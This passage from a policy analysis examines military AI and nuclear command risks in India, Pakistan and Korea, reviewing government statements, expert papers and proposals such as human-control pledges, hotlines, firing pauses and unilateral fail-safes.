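Pakistan has used stronger language. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif addressed the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025). According to Dawn, he said that AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited", and that AI-driven command and control systems were part of a "grave danger". In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Pakistan warned that AI without guardrails "risks accelerating decision-making beyond human control".

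Asif's speech was partly a complaint about India. He said that in May 2025 one nuclear-armed state had attacked another with autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A ban on autonomous weapons would limit India's larger programme more than Pakistan's.

Just over two months later, Pakistan abstained on the resolution that demanded human control of nuclear command. It may have disliked the request to publish its policy, since it keeps much of its nuclear doctrine secret, or been unwilling to accept a limit that India had not accepted. Both explanations are guesses. A ban on all military AI without human control would also cover nuclear launches, so Pakistan's position implies a promise like India's, though Asif's quoted remarks do not state it explicitly.

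### North Korea's silence

North Korea has published a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike and a constitution that lets Kim delegate nuclear authority. But it is not known to have said what role AI might play in either, or to have promised that people would make every launch decision.

Kim has a reason not to promise that a person would always decide on retaliation, because that promise would weaken his claim that retaliation is automatic. But North Korea discloses little about most military matters, so its silence on this one is weak evidence that it is building an automatic system.

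### From the SIPRI volumes to the Asia-Pacific papers

In an earlier project, SIPRI held workshops with regional experts and published their essays in a volume on East Asia in 2019 and one on South Asia in 2020. The essays are better evidence of what specialists fear than of what secret systems do. One of the project's main conclusions was that a rival's investment in AI could make a state fear for its ability to retaliate, even if the rival kept AI out of its nuclear forces.

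APLN papers from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree, and they can draw on the experience of armies that already use AI and on the fighting of May 2025. Contributors include Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of an Indian think tank, Suon Choi of a South Korean defence research institute, Salma Malik of a university in Islamabad, and Sahar Khan, an independent analyst who used to work at think tanks in Washington.

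None of the governments or experts expects a machine to take over nuclear launches in the region soon. Patil and Rawat see no prospect of automation in India's nuclear command in the short to medium term, because of political and military priorities and limited resources. The argument about priorities is stronger than the one about resources, since India already automates much of its missile defence and a simple launch timer would cost very little. Malik (2026), in *Nuclear Faultlines and South Korea's Choices*, writes that fully autonomous launches may still be science fiction and that the shrinking time for decisions is the more immediate danger.

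Experts on the region think a nuclear crisis is more likely to start with conventional weapons than with nuclear systems. Sahar Khan is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For example, an air defence computer might mistake a stray drone for the start of an attack. If its crew believed the computer and fired, and the other side retaliated, two nuclear-armed states would be fighting before their political leaders learned of the mistake. This could happen without a malfunction in any nuclear system.

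Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, describes how this could happen in Korea. The South Korean military already uses AI to analyse surveillance footage along the border. It is adding AI analysis and automated decision support to the command network it shares with US forces, which it hopes to have working by 2029. It also plans to use AI throughout its three-part strategy against North Korea:

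- In Kill Chain, AI would identify and track targets, so that commanders could decide on a strike sooner.
- In missile defence, it would predict trajectories, filter out false alarms and assign interceptors.
- In the punishment plan, it would manage target lists, assess damage and support decisions about retaliation.

Choi thinks these improvements would strengthen deterrence but might also lead North Korea to believe it has to use its nuclear weapons early. A highly connected network is also fragile. If North Korea jammed one communications hub to protect a few launchers, much of the South's network might fail, and officers in Seoul could mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

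Patil and Rawat are more hopeful about warning software, which they think could reduce false alarms, and Choi expects the same from combining several sensors. India used a similar argument to explain its abstention. The benefit depends partly on whether officers are willing to doubt the software's results.

### Where national viewpoints divide them

Patil and Rawat want AI to only make suggestions in nuclear matters, but they would allow it far more freedom in conventional war, where they think restraint could make an army lose the initiative. This separation suits India, which has the stronger conventional forces. It is harder to maintain if conventional fighting is the most likely way for a nuclear crisis to begin.

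Sahar Khan writes that Pakistan is among the more vocal supporters of binding limits on autonomous weapons, while India prefers flexible rules that keep its options open. Each position fits the country's military interests, which makes a joint treaty unlikely, though the arguments may still be valid. Khan sees room for agreement on keeping nuclear decisions with humans, because neither government has shown support for letting machines make them.

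Malik gives much of the credit for keeping the May 2025 conflict below the nuclear threshold to Pakistan's "deliberate restraint" and to outside intervention. Indian officials would probably point instead to the limits India set on its own strikes. Malik also argues that the use of AI-enabled weapons and drones in the conflict showed how events can move too fast for political leaders to control. Missiles did move faster than diplomacy on the last night, but AI was not clearly the cause, because the BrahMos missile was fast long before the recent advances in AI.

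Choi writes from the perspective of South Korea, which is adding AI to its plans for striking North Korea, and recommends safeguards without suggesting that Seoul give up those plans. No North Korean author takes part in the discussion, so outsiders are inferring what Pyongyang fears.

### Promises of human control

Sahar Khan proposes that India and Pakistan both declare that nuclear launch authority will stay under meaningful human control. India has already come close to making such a declaration. The pledge would not have changed the crises of 2019 and 2025 or the accidental launch of 2022, because none of them is known to have involved an automated decision to fire a missile.

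A pledge could still help in a future crisis if it made each government less afraid that the other's computers might launch without warning. But neither could verify that the other was keeping it, and governments can weaken the wording later. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, as Saalman points out, a Chinese policy paper referred only to human control of "relevant weapons systems".

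The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, a government could promise that no timer or computer would release launch codes, and that two people in different places would have to confirm every order. These promises would also be hard to verify, but they would give a country's own engineers and officers a clear rule.

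### Notification and hotlines

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before they test ballistic missiles, and in 2007 to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither agreement clearly covered India's accidental launch in 2022, which apparently involved a non-nuclear cruise missile and was not a planned test.

The two governments could extend both agreements to every missile that might cross the border. In 2022, the missile had probably flown for three to four minutes before Pakistani radar detected it. If India had sent a warning within two minutes of the launch, it would have reached Pakistan before the radar track appeared, and Pakistani officers would have had a reason to treat the track as a possible accident from the start.

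A wider agreement would help only if officers used it. According to Bloomberg's sources, India did not use the existing military hotline during the accident. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's head of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart more than six hours before the two men agreed a ceasefire. The governments could require a duty officer to answer within a few minutes, even if no general is available.

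Sahar Khan also wants a separate channel for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for working out who sent a drone and what it was doing. It would be most useful when both sides wanted to correct a mistake. It would have helped less on the night of 7 May 2025, when Pakistan's military denied sending drones into India, because the same officers could have repeated the denial over it. A hotline could also help with false media. An Indian officer could at least have used one to ask about the fake audio of a Pakistani nuclear alert that reportedly circulated that month.

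The main problem in Korea is that the North stopped answering the South's routine hotline calls in April 2023. Choi recommends communication with Pyongyang "to whatever extent possible" and suggests using AI surveillance of the border zone to check that both sides keep their agreements. Such footage might have helped establish how recently someone had laid the mine that injured two South Korean soldiers in September 2026. However, North Korea would have little reason to trust footage from the South's cameras alone.

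Malik argues that Seoul should lead a regional dialogue on military AI and nuclear risk, because existing Asian forums lack the mandate or avoid confrontation. Even without North Korea, such a dialogue could produce rules for South Korea and the United States to follow on their own, such as the joint AI safeguards Choi proposes for the alliance.

### Pauses before firing

Sahar Khan suggests that automated air defences should need a second confirmation before they widen their list of targets during an unclear alert. This rule would have been more likely to prevent the 2019 accident at Srinagar, where India shot down its own helicopter, than any of the region's other recent accidents. Air traffic controllers knew the helicopter was returning, so a call to them could have corrected the missile crew's mistake.

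A pause matters more when the target is moving faster. Suppose a low-flying object comes into a ground radar's view 34 km away, as in the earlier Nur Khan example.

| Object | Speed | Time to arrive | Time left after a one-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter or slow drone | 200 km/h | About 10 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Fast cruise missile | 900 m/s | 38 seconds | None |

Requiring the pause only for slow objects would protect most helicopters and still let crews fire at cruise missiles without pausing. It would not protect a returning fighter jet, which can look much like a missile on radar. An enemy who learned of the rule might also send slow drones to exploit it, but losing a minute against one drone is usually much less harmful than shooting down the wrong aircraft in a crisis.

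### Keeping clear of nuclear command

Khan also proposes an informal understanding that neither India nor Pakistan will launch cyberattacks on systems close to nuclear command. A partial precedent is the two countries' 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, lists of which they exchange every January. That agreement covers places such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not military headquarters.

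A ban on cyberattacks would not have covered the most alarming events of May 2025, because India used drones and missiles. A ban on any strike near nuclear command would have protected the Nur Khan air base. But India would be unlikely to accept such a ban, because Pakistan could shelter ordinary military aircraft by parking them next to a nuclear headquarters.

A stricter approach would keep AI out of any network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. This could stop a false track in an air defence computer from reaching the officers who advise on nuclear use. But India's nuclear command probably relies on the same radar data as its automated missile defence, so India would have to build a second warning network or use up the few minutes available comparing tracks by hand. An easier compromise would be to label every computer-generated warning and require officers to check it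 against the original radar data.

### Safeguards a government can adopt alone

Patil and Rawat recommend fail-safe measures, which are safeguards against accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use. They compare these measures to India's no-first-use policy, because a government can adopt either without waiting for its rival. They also propose exercises in which officials rehearse decisions with AI systems that are working normally, damaged or under cyberattack.

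This approach addresses accidents like the one in 2022 better than a promise about AI does. If the air force's account of the connectors is right, an internal review might have found that one forgotten step could fire a missile, and engineers could have added a lock that did not depend on the crew's memory. India could have done the review without Pakistan's consent and without revealing secrets to it.

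APLN's *Group Statement* urged all nuclear-armed states to act, but suggested that the five recognised by the NPT make the first joint declaration, around the treaty's review conference in April 2026. India, Pakistan and North Korea are not among the five, but each could carry out its own review. A secret review would make a government safer from its own mistakes, but its rivals would have no reason to feel reassured unless it disclosed some of what it had changed.
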